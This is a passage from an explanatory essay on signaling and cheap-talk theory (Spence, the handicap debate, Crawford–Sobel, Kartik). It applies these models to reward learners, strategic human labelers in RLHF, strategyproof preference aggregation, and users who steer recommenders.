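Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers will then get either y* or none, since any other amount costs more without raising their pay. A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so they go without if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2 with it, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, the employer's expectations come true, and education shows exactly which workers are more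 productive.

This works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone y, the more productive workers would get it only if y* were below 1, and then the others would get it too. Both groups gain the same amount from looking productive, so only a difference in cost can make them behave differently. Even that isn't always enough. If people could buy only 1 or 3 units of education, three units would be too expensive for the productive workers and one unit would be too cheap to deter the others.

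Raising the requirement y* from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't make the signal more accurate, but it reduces what productive workers keep from 1.45 to 1.05. If the groups were equally large and nobody could get an education, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and all the workers would be better off.

Spence also shows that men and women with identical abilities and signaling costs can face different education requirements. If the employer takes sex into account, it learns only about men from what men do, so productive men might need 1.1 units of education and productive women 1.9. The same could happen with a reward learner that interprets each user group's behavior separately.

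Spence's model also has pooling equilibria like the one in the concert-ticket example. If the employer pays the average of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education, and 1 to anyone with less, all the workers get the 0.4 units, because the education costs them at most 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5.

### The handicap debate

Biologists had a similar puzzle, because peahens benefit from choosing healthy mates, but even an unhealthy peacock benefits from looking healthy. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments like the peacock's tail are reliable because they burden their owners, and he later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals. Zahavi and Zahavi later wrote in a book that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly."

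In *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, Penn and Számadó (2019) credit its wide acceptance to a mathematical model that Alan Grafen published in 1990. In Grafen's model, males choose how much to advertise, and the same advertisement costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Better males advertise more, and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that honest signals are necessarily costly and wasteful, and that Zahavi had been right.

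According to Penn and Számadó, however, the model is nearly identical to earlier models in economics such as Spence's, and its signals are honest because a little extra advertising costs worse males more. The conclusion that honest males incur a positive cost depends on a separate assumption that the worst males incur none. If a bigger advertisement always costs more than a smaller one, every better male must then bear some cost.

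Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, used an extreme example to show that honest signals can be free. In their example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality at no cost, since a lower claim would make it look worse and a higher one would kill it. The sudden jump in cost isn't essential, because they also found smooth cost functions for Grafen's model under which honest males bear almost no cost.

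The cost that honest signalers bear is different from the cost of deviating, which is what a signaler would lose by sending a signal that doesn't fit its type. The cost of deviating keeps signals honest, and an observer may never see anyone bear it in a population where everyone is honest.

Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A large bib takes few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. This works because a sparrow can check a rival's strength by starting a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genes when she chooses him, so the cost that keeps his tail an honest signal has to come from growing and carrying it. Lachmann and colleagues predict low-cost signals where the sender's and receiver's interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

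They add that signalers tend to find easier ways to produce a costly signal, which can eventually make it unreliable. For instance, a casual listener who wants concert tickets could mute the speakers and leave the album playing all night. When the cost is a penalty that others impose, the signaler can't reduce it this way. But the size of the penalty depends on what the receiver thinks the signal was, so misunderstandings hurt honest signalers. A platform that punishes users for gaming its recommendations would also punish honest users whenever it mistook their unusual tastes for a trick.

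Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general argument for why the cost paid and the cost of deviating are separate. In their models, a signaler asks for an amount z of some resource, such as food from a parent, and the receiver would ideally give it ẑ. B(z) is the signaler's benefit from getting z, and T(z) is whatever else the signal does to its fitness. In the simplest case, its total fitness is

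w(z) = B(z) + T(z).

At ẑ, the signaler would still benefit from getting more, so B′(ẑ) is positive. For ẑ to be its best request, T′(ẑ) must equal −B′(ẑ), so that asking for slightly more loses as much as it gains. The total must also curve downward there, so B″(ẑ) + T″(ẑ) < 0. Neither condition involves T(ẑ), the effect that honest signalers experience. It can be a cost, zero or a benefit, because adding a constant to all of a signaler's options doesn't change which one is best.

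These conditions only compare ẑ with nearby requests, so the signaler might still prefer to stay silent. Spence's productive workers would skip education if y* were above 2. The cost of a signal can therefore be too high for honest people to bother sending it, but raising the cost only for them doesn't deter liars.

### An experiment with both costs

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, varied the two costs in a laboratory game with 196 students in Budapest. The computer assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender picked one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints. All senders wanted the prize, but receivers earned money by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing it to low-quality ones.

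One of two symbols was meant to indicate high quality. Depending on the treatment, high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use it, used it for free, or received 100 forints for using it. The researchers also varied how much more this symbol cost than the other for each type of sender.

| Extra cost for low quality | Extra cost for high quality | Honest signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 56% |
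| 1,500 | 200 | 71% |

In the last row, a low-quality sender loses 300 forints by imitating a high-quality one, even if the receiver believes the imitation. A high-quality sender gains 1,000 by using the symbol if the receiver believes it. Receivers did better than chance only in this arrangement, and they decided correctly only 58 percent of the time.

The amount high-quality senders paid made no significant difference to honesty. Signals were honest 60 percent of the time when they paid, 57 percent when the symbol was free and 59 percent when they received a bonus. This counts against the handicap principle, though it isn't a very sensitive test, because the payments differed by at most 200 forints while the extra costs differed by up to 1,500. The finding that a bonus didn't stop people from being honest is more convincing than the finding that the amount paid made no difference.

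### The honesty condition for a reward learner

The same reasoning applies to a person who might act as if they had a different goal. Let d_θ be the behavior of people with goal θ, and consider someone with goal θ′ who might imitate it. Their own best behavior, if nobody were watching, is d_θ′. They get V_θ′(d) from whichever behavior d they choose, plus G_θ′(θ) if the learner then concludes that their goal is θ, or G_θ′(θ′) if it gets their goal right. They have no reason to imitate if

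V_θ′(d_θ′) + G_θ′(θ′) ≥ V_θ′(d_θ) + G_θ′(θ).

Rearranging gives the honesty condition:

G_θ′(θ) − G_θ′(θ′) ≤ V_θ′(d_θ′) − V_θ′(d_θ).

The left side is what the person would gain by passing for someone with goal θ, and the right side is the reward they would lose by behaving as if they had that goal. For Spence's less productive workers, the gain is 1 and the loss is y*, so the condition is y* ≥ 1.

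In a separating equilibrium, people with goal θ must also prefer their own behavior, d_θ. If d_θ is a special demonstration, recognition must be worth at least as much to them as the demonstration costs. There is no such cost if they would have done d_θ anyway.

Suppose a canteen has too few vegetarian meals and reserves them for people its ordering system classifies as vegetarian. A meat eater would sometimes like a reserved meal, so passing for a vegetarian would be worth 5 to them over a year. If the system relies on a quiz in which people choose between pictures of dishes, the meat eater can pick the vegetarian ones and lose nothing. If it relies on a month of actual lunches, they have to give up about 20 meals they would have preferred. At a loss of 1 per meal, they would lose about 20 to gain 5, while a real vegetarian loses nothing under either method.

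This is why choices with real consequences can be better evidence than staged ones. In a staged choice, the right side of the honesty condition is close to zero, so even a small gain makes lying worthwhile. But the consequences have to fall on the person choosing. If the meat eater could give the vegetarian lunches to a colleague, the month of orders would be little better evidence than the quiz.

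A demonstration doesn't prove anything just because it is expensive. If the canteen reserved meals for anyone who paid a fee of 3, vegetarians and meat eaters would both pay it. A fee of 8 would keep the meat eaters out, and vegetarians would still pay it if a reserved meal was worth more than 8 to them. Everyone faces the same fee, so the higher fee separates the two groups only because vegetarians gain more from a reserved meal. Penn and Számadó describe biological models that work this way. To interpret such a signal, a learner needs to estimate what people with other goals would lose and gain by sending it.

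A literal learner considers the loss in this comparison but ignores the gain. Under the Boltzmann model, someone with goal θ′ is exp(−β · L) times as likely to choose d_θ as d_θ′, where L is the right side of the honesty condition. If the person also anticipates the learner's response and would gain G by being mistaken for someone with goal θ, the factor is exp(−β · (L − G)). With β = 2, L = 1 and G = 0.8, the literal learner uses a factor of 0.14, but the correct factor is 0.67.

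### A homeowner with a reason to lie

The lawn game shows what can happen when the condition fails. Originally, the homeowner and the robot had the same payoff. Now suppose a homeowner who forbids walking on the grass would privately gain k if the robot crossed it, because the delivery company pays more for damaged lawns than the seedlings are worth. The robot represents the company and still gets 2 from a permitted crossing and −4 from a forbidden one. A homeowner who walks on the grass still loses 0.5 if they permit crossing and 1 if they forbid it.

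The code in which grass means "permitted" remains a separating equilibrium as long as k is at most 1. At k = 0.8, a homeowner who forbids crossing would lose 1 by walking on the grass and gain only 0.8 from the robot's mistake. But this margin is small, so if homeowners are noisily rational with β = 2 and expect the robot to cross after every walk on the grass, 40 percent of those who forbid crossing will walk there anyway. After a walk on the grass, the robot then assigns "permitted" a probability of only 70 percent, just above the two thirds it needs to cross.

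The reversed code, in which grass means "forbidden", now fails for any positive k. Under it, a homeowner who forbids crossing would have to spend 1 on a warning, but they would rather choose the pavement and let the robot cross.

At k = 3, the better code fails too. If the robot always crossed after seeing a walk on the grass, the homeowner who forbids it would gain 3 − 1 = 2 by walking there. But if all of these homeowners did so, the robot would learn nothing and go round, and the walk would be a waste. The result is partial pooling. Homeowners who permit crossing always walk on the grass, and those who forbid it do so half the time. After seeing a walk on the grass, the robot's belief is

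P(permitted | grass) = (1 · 1/2) / (1 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 2/3,

which makes it indifferent between crossing and going round. It crosses one time in three. A homeowner who forbids crossing then gets 1/3 · 3 − 1 = 0 on average from walking on the grass, the same as from taking the pavement.

| | k = 0.8 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who forbids walks on the grass | Never | Half the time |
| Robot's belief in "permitted" after grass | 1 | 2/3 |
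| Robot crosses after grass | Always | One time in three |
| Payoff if the homeowner permits | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Payoff if the homeowner forbids | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's average payoff | 1 | 0 |

Homeowners who lie end up no better off than when everyone was honest, and the honest ones lose most of their payoff because the robot often ignores them. If k rises further, liars still walk on the grass half the time, but the robot has to cross less often to keep them indifferent. Once k is above 4, the robot crosses so rarely that honest homeowners no longer think it worth getting their shoes wet, and everyone takes the pavement.

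At k = 3, there is still an equilibrium in which every homeowner takes the pavement, if the robot is suspicious enough of anyone who walks on the grass. The intuitive criterion can no longer rule this equilibrium out, because a homeowner who forbids crossing might now gain from walking on the grass.

Real learners may not arrive at partial pooling. Most of the algorithms that Sahitaj and colleagues tested failed to reach equilibria that require randomizing. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, however, simulates evolution in a game where a child can signal that it is in need and complete honesty requires a fairly costly signal. Partly honest signaling evolved far more readily than the costly, completely honest kind.

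Learning is easiest when the sender does better by being honest, whatever the receiver does. Sahitaj and colleagues give an example in which the sender earns 1.5 for sending the signal that matches its type and another 1 if the receiver responds correctly, so a false signal always leaves the sender worse off. They prove that each game in a class that includes this one has only one equilibrium, and that under suitable learning rules the players' average behavior approaches it from any starting point.

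The designers of a delivery robot can also fix its behavior in advance. Suppose they program it to cross after 30 percent of walks on the grass, and homeowners know this. At k = 3, a liar would get 0.3 · 3 − 1 = −0.1 from walking on the grass, and so stays on the pavement. An honest homeowner gets 0.3 · 2 − 0.5 = 0.1 and walks on the grass. The walk now reveals that crossing is permitted, and the robot earns an average of 0.3 per visit instead of 0. However, the robot must still go round after 70 percent of these walks, even though crossing is permitted.

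### Lying a little

People can exaggerate many claims a little or a lot. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who can misstate their type by any amount but bears a cost for doing so, such as a fine, the effort of faking evidence or a bad conscience. Kartik finds that senders almost always claim to be a higher type than they would if the receiver already knew the truth.

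Here is a simple version with a household robot that several flatmates share. Each flatmate tells it how urgent their task is. Someone whose task has urgency t would like the robot to treat it as t + b. If they claim m and the robot acts on a, their loss is

(a − t − b)² + c · (m − t)²,

where c measures how much they mind lying. If the scale has no ends, there is an equilibrium in which everyone exaggerates by b/c and the robot subtracts b/c from every claim. With b = 2 and c = 1, a person with urgency 3 claims 5, and the robot acts on 3.

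The robot corrects for the exaggeration, but a flatmate who stopped exaggerating would be worse off. If someone truthfully claimed 3, the robot would treat their task as a 1, and their loss would rise from 8 to 16. If the robot took claims literally, people would exaggerate by only 1, but the robot would overestimate every task by 1.

Doubling the cost parameter c halves the exaggeration. As c approaches zero, claims grow without limit, and when messages are free this equilibrium no longer exists. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* provides a framework for the cases between free messages and claims that nobody can fake.

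Real scales usually have a maximum. If it is 10, a flatmate with urgency 9 can't claim 11, so they claim 10, and so do people with somewhat different urgencies. In Kartik's model, some people pool on the highest messages however costly lying is. A learner should therefore expect the top of a rating scale to distinguish people less well than the middle, at least when people have something to gain from a high rating.

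### What a teacher's cost buys

Teachers also send costly signals, even though no one doubts their honesty. In the original lawn game, the homeowner gets their shoes wet to show that the robot may cross. People showing a partner how strong the jumper tiles were took risky jumps that lowered their expected score. If signals are costly in order to deter liars, these teachers seem to have had no need for costly ones.

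The cost of a teacher's signals makes them clearer and isn't needed to make them credible. Lachmann and colleagues call the cost of getting a message across its efficacy cost, and distinguish it from any cost needed to keep the message honest. When a teacher and a learner have the same payoff, the left side of the honesty condition is never positive, so the teacher has no reason to lie even if lying has no cost.

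One way to tell the two kinds of cost apart is to consider what happens when the signal's cost falls. On a dry day, the homeowner loses nothing by walking on the grass if crossing is permitted and 0.5 if it is forbidden, because the only harm is to the seedlings. When the homeowner and the robot have the same payoff, dry weather helps, because the walk is as clear as before and the homeowner's shoes stay dry. At k = 0.8, dry weather ruins the signal, because a homeowner who forbids crossing would now lose only 0.5 by lying and gain 0.8. Making demonstrations easier therefore helps when users are trying to teach, but it can make demonstrations less reliable when users have something to gain from a false impression.

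## Costless reports from people who want to sway the learner

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers can give a false rating as easily as a true one. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they take no effort to send and nobody can check them. If every applicant wants a job and can get it by saying "I'm a good worker", the employer learns nothing from hearing it. But when people's interests partly overlap, their messages can be informative even if lying takes no effort.

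### How much a biased rater can convey

Suppose a company asks a nurse how risky various medical questions are, so that it can decide how cautious its chatbot should be with each one. The nurse knows a question's risk, t, while the company considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The company wants the level of caution, a, to equal t, but the nurse wants it to be a little higher, at t + b. The company's loss is (a − t)² and the nurse's is (a − t − b)². The company knows the nurse's bias, b.

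The nurse won't simply report t. If the company believed the reports, the nurse would do better to report t + b. If the company subtracted b from every report, the nurse would add 2b, and so on. (The flatmates' exaggeration settled at a fixed amount only because they minded lying.)

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of games like this one, the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

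A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives where the intervals lie. With two of them, the nurse says "low" if the risk is below a cut t₁ and "high" if it is above. The company responds with the average risk in that interval, which is t₁/2 or (1 + t₁)/2. If the risk is exactly t₁, the nurse has to be indifferent between the two messages, so the caution they want must lie halfway between the two responses:

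t₁ + b = (t₁/2 + (1 + t₁)/2) / 2, which gives t₁ = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the company sets the caution to 0.15 after a report of "low" and 0.65 after "high". For a question with a risk of 0.25, the nurse wants a caution of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they truthfully say "low". Exaggerating would make the chatbot more cautious than even the nurse wants, because "high" covers such a wide range.

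With more intervals, the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length δ, then N intervals have a total length of Nδ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since δ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the nurse can convey at most two. Even a bias of 0.01 allows only seven, too few to make full use of a ten-point scale. At b = 1/4, the cut reaches 0. The nurse would then say "high" about any question with a risk above zero, so the company can't learn anything from the reports at this bias or any larger one.

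It is also always an equilibrium for the company to ignore the nurse, who then has no reason to say anything informative. At b = 0.1, the company's expected loss is about 0.083 if it ignores the nurse and 0.031 in the equilibrium with two intervals. The nurse's expected loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. Sobel and Crawford prove that, under some further assumptions, before the sender learns the truth, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals.

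Both would do better still if the company could promise to take every report literally. The nurse would report t + 0.1 and get the caution they want, and the company would lose at most 0.1² = 0.01. But once the company has a report, it would rather subtract 0.1, and a nurse who expects this will exaggerate more. So a literal learner can do better here than one that interprets each report correctly, but only if people trust it to stay literal.

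### Many raters and one model

A rater who is one of many has another reason to exaggerate, which is to offset the others. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), by Hao and Duan, gives the example of a user who, on a scale from 0 to 10, rates answers 0 or 10 to pull the average toward their own preference.

Suppose five raters say how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their real preferences are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If they are honest, the average is 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by saying 10. If all five are strategic, their reports can settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The average is 5 again, but a learner that takes the reports literally would conclude that most of the raters have extreme tastes.

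Exaggeration doesn't help if the developer uses the median. If the rater who wants 8 says 10, the median stays at 5. That rater could move it only by saying a number below 5, which would make the chatbot less formal.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem for systems that learn from comparisons. In its model, k labelers each compare n pairs of answers that the developer chose in advance. An answer has several features, and a labeler's reward from it is the sum of those features, weighted by the labeler's preferences θ. Honest labelers choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic labeler cares only about how good the final system is by their real preferences, and answers as a person with some other θ would. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by doing this, whatever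 the others do.

A labeler can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently, even when comparisons don't include a rating of how strong the preference is. Someone who slightly prefers short answers might honestly choose the shorter one 55 percent of the time. If they choose it every time, the preference looks strong.

Existing methods are not strategyproof. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the first labeler cares only about one feature, say brevity, and the second only about another, say friendliness. Style A scores 1/2 on both features, while style B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on friendliness. A method that maximizes total reward chooses A, with a total of 1 compared with 3/4 for B. Now suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like brevity. The totals then appear to be 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, so the method chooses B. The first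 labeler gains 1/4 by lying, and the second loses 1/2. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect whichever labeler is worst off.

A single liar can do far more damage than this. For example, 100 labelers might each mildly want answers to cite sources, while one wants jokes. The method must choose between a style full of sources and a style with a trace of humor and a lot of bold text. Nobody cares about bold text, but the labeler who wants jokes claims to love it, so the method chooses the second style and loses almost all of the possible reward. This is a worst case, and it requires the other labelers' preferences to be weak. The lie succeeds because the method allows one labeler's preferences to be as strong as those of the other 100 combined.

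### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. Their proof treats labelers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which one voter must be a dictator if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and nobody can gain by misreporting. Drawing the dictator at random doesn't remove the limit. Suppose ten labelers each have a favorite style that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise style at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a random dictator would choose a style worth about 1 in total.

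To get around this limit, they assume more about the task. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in three steps:

1. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately, with a margin of error. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that makes the labeler's answers most probable.)
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labelers' preferences. It does this for every combination of preferences within the margins of error.
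3. It scores each possible policy using whichever of these medians is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

The extra assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for instance making answers shorter without making them less friendly. The best policy then depends only on whether the median labeler likes or dislikes each feature. Labelers can't get shorter answers by lying about friendliness, and exaggerating doesn't help because it can't change whether the median is positive or negative. But the assumption also rules out the trade-off that made lying worthwhile in the two-labeler example, and real writing styles often involve such trade-offs.

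With perfect estimates, a labeler can never gain by lying. With limited data, estimation errors can put the median on the wrong side of zero, so lying may help. The most a labeler can expect to gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons halves the bound. The bound also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover the policies that the algorithm might choose.

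The resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount that grows roughly like

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n).

Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The first term relies on the median labeler's preference approaching the average preference as the group grows, which is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically. But if 60 percent of labelers slightly dislike jokes and 40 percent love them, the median preference is against jokes and the average is in favor, no matter how many people the developer asks.

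Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favorable result for the standard method of pooling everyone's comparisons to train one model. They prove that labelers do as well on average with the trained model as they would if it picked one of them at random for each question and followed that person's label. This requires that the training questions resemble the ones people ask later. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, a label shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Someone who prefers answer A then can't do better than to say so, which makes the pooled method strategyproof.

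The two results differ because the methods use the labels differently. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulate choose the single policy that looks best overall, so misreporting the intensity of a preference can change which one they choose. The model that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze varies its answers roughly in proportion to the votes. If a method ignores intensity, a large majority with weak preferences can outvote a small minority with very strong ones, and in theory nearly all of the achievable welfare can be lost. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The data show how much welfare these people would lose under a rule that ignores intensity, but not whether any of them would have lied under another rule.

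Standard training on pooled comparisons works much like a Borda count, an election in which an option earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore hurt a strong rival to their favorite by ranking it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that choose an option if it beats every other one head to head.

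Payment can also discourage lying by making it cost money, which helps meet the honesty condition. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes a payment based on how well a person's ranking agrees with other people's, so nobody has to know the right answer. If raters' beliefs about one another meet a certain condition, ranking honestly gives them the best chance of reaching any given level of payment. But a rater who also cares what the model does may accept a lower payment to influence it.

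A learner can encourage honesty by giving honest labelers more influence. Hao and Duan do this by adjusting each labeler's weight over time. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), the goal is likewise to find rules that give honest workers more influence or payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe Hao and Duan's approach as an attempt to identify the most accurate labeler. That goal makes more sense for questions with a right answer than for matters of taste.

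### Strategic raters and careless ones

These theorems describe what strategic raters could do, not how many raters are strategic. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) offers strategic labelers as a hypothesis, calling them a "natural scenario", and Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise hypothesize that labelers might misreport to spread their own views.

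There is some evidence that people misreport in other settings. The Blink-182 listener did so on purpose, though the recommender they were steering served only them. Many senders competing for a prize in the Budapest experiment also sent false signals. But paid labelers may care much less about what a chatbot ends up doing than those senders cared about the prize.

Wrong labels alone aren't evidence that people are trying to sway the learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive labelers separately from strategic and ideologically motivated ones. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa et al. (2025) found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. Models improved when the researchers removed the labels their method identified as wrong, but identifying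 wrong labels doesn't explain why people gave them.

Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, point to sixty years of research in which people answered questions without having a real opinion, or made up a preference on the spot. They say this is common for judgments about values. Such people aren't lying, and paying them to be honest wouldn't give them an opinion to report.

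Careless answers usually make a labeler's preference look weaker than it is, while strategic exaggeration makes it look stronger. Suppose a labeler's honest answers favor formal writing 80 percent of the time. If they answer a fifth of the questions at random, that share falls to 74 percent. If they exaggerate to make the model more formal, it rises toward 100 percent.

A learner can't tell exaggeration from a sincere strong preference from the labels alone. To help separate them, researchers could tell some labelers that their answers will train a model and others that they won't. Strategic labelers should answer differently depending on what they were told. Careless labelers might also pay more attention, and so answer more consistently, when their answers matter. The researchers would therefore need to check whether labelers who think they are training a model are more consistent than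 attentive people are when nothing is at stake.

### Committing to rely on the data less

The flatmates who shared a household robot all exaggerated by the same amount, so the robot could subtract it. This doesn't work if some of them exaggerate more than others and the robot doesn't know which. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Their main result is that a decision maker should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than will seem best once the data are in.

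In terms of the robot, let η be the urgency that a flatmate would claim if claims had no influence, and let x be the urgency they actually claim. The robot gives their task the priority

y = w · x + w₀,

where w is the weight it puts on claims and w₀ is a constant. The robot wants y to match η, but every flatmate wants a higher priority. Exaggerating costs them (x − η)² / (2mγ), where γ is how readily this particular flatmate exaggerates and m is how easy it is to exaggerate in general. Raising a claim by one unit gains w in priority, so a flatmate exaggerates until the cost of going further is also w:

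x = η + m · w · γ.

If w is 0, claims are perfectly honest and the robot ignores them. As w increases, differences between claims depend more on who exaggerates and less on whose task is urgent.

Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. The robot can choose w₀ to cancel the average exaggeration, so only differences between flatmates cause errors. If it collects claims made under a weight w and then works out the best way to predict η from them, the best weight is 1 / (1 + w²). A fixed point is a weight that remains the best one after people have responded to it. Here it solves

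w = 1 / (1 + w²),

which gives about 0.68. This is what happens in equilibrium if the robot can't commit.

A robot that can commit should instead take into account how its weight affects the claims. Its average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real urgency, and the second is the error from responding to exaggeration. The total is lowest at a weight of about 0.59. The table instead splits this total into the error that would remain even if the robot made the best linear use of the claims it received, and the extra error from using them differently.

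| Rule | Weight | Error left by the claims | Extra error from how the robot uses them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore claims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Assume nobody exaggerates more than anyone else | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the fixed point, the robot already makes the best use of the claims, so slightly lowering the weight it gives them does almost no harm and makes them more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight to commit to is therefore below any positive fixed point, at least among rules that are linear in the data.

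Commitment reduces the error by only about 9 percent in this example. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best committed weight is never less than about 79 percent of the fixed point, however easy it is to manipulate the data. Commitment can matter much more if people with less urgent tasks exaggerate the most. In an extreme case, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best commitment is almost perfect.

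The advice can also reverse if γ is part of what the robot is trying to match. A flatmate may exaggerate more because a high priority matters more to them, and that might be useful for the robot to learn. With m = 1 and no correlation, the robot should commit to a weight above the fixed point once γ makes up more than about 38 percent of what it is trying to match.

The model also assumes that exaggerating has some downside for the person doing it. As that downside disappears, m grows without limit, and both the fixed point and the best committed weight shrink to zero. The company could take the nurse literally because the nurse wanted a particular level of caution and would stop exaggerating once they got it, whereas these flatmates always want a higher priority.

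### Keeping the commitment

The robot has an incentive to break its promise, because once the flatmates have made their claims expecting a weight of 0.59, the best weight for interpreting them is 0.74. If the robot switches to 0.74, it makes better decisions this time, but the flatmates will expect a higher weight next time and exaggerate more. The delivery robot that had to ignore most honest walks on the grass faced the same incentive.

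A developer could break the promise in good faith by regularly refitting the robot to its latest data. With known urgencies to train on, refitting would move the weight from 0.59 to 0.74, then to 0.64 and 0.71, and eventually to 0.68. Each update looks like an improvement on the data the developer has at the time. A commitment would therefore have to survive retraining. For example, the developer could publish the weight so that an outsider can check that it hasn't changed.

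It also helps if the decision maker has market power. Frankel and Kartik point out that a large search engine can gain by relying less on the parts of a web page that site owners manipulate, because owners tailor their pages to that search engine. One college among many can't change how much students prepare for admissions tests by giving test scores less weight, so it would only be making worse use of its information than its competitors. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention, or even collusion, could improve accuracy in such markets.

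Another solution is to put an intermediary between the data and the decision maker. Frankel and Kartik discuss a 2020 model by Ian Ball in which the intermediary combines several measurements into one score and commits to how it weights them. It can give less weight to the measurements that are easiest to manipulate. The decision maker can use the score however it likes, but it never sees the separate measurements, so it can't undo the weighting.

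## People who steer what a recommender learns about them

People who use a recommender have to live with its recommendations, so they have a direct reason to influence what it learns about them. Paid labelers, by contrast, often have little to do with the chatbot they help train. Recommenders also provide the best evidence that ordinary people deliberately signal to a reward learner.

### A test that doesn't require knowing people's tastes

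A listener may skip a song because they dislike it or just because they don't want more like it, and a log of skips doesn't distinguish the two. To tell them apart directly, a researcher would have to know the listener's real taste, which is what the recommender is meant to learn.

Cen and colleagues get around this by using a difference between their naive and strategic users. Only a strategic user's behavior depends on beliefs about the algorithm and on how long the interaction will last, and neither of these changes how much anyone enjoys a song. A researcher can therefore give randomly chosen groups different beliefs about the algorithm or about what comes afterward, draw everyone's songs in the same way, and compare how the groups behave. Random assignment makes the groups' tastes similar on average, whatever those tastes are, so if the groups behave differently, some of the people in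 them aren't naive.

The test can't prove that everyone is naive, because strategic users might not believe what they were told, or might react in opposite ways that cancel out. It also doesn't measure how many people are strategic, since it compares averages.

### The music experiment

Cen and colleagues ran this test with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player drew songs at random from popular tracks in 16 genres, so nothing a participant did in these sessions affected what they heard next.

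The experiment had a three-by-two design. Half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, the researchers also divided participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the third no new information.

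On average, people liked or disliked 11.7 songs if they had heard that likes and dislikes counted, and 6.4 if they had heard that listening time counted. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The group given no new information was in between.

Expecting recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and click 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They spent less time on each song, and seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information about their tastes.

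Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation here:

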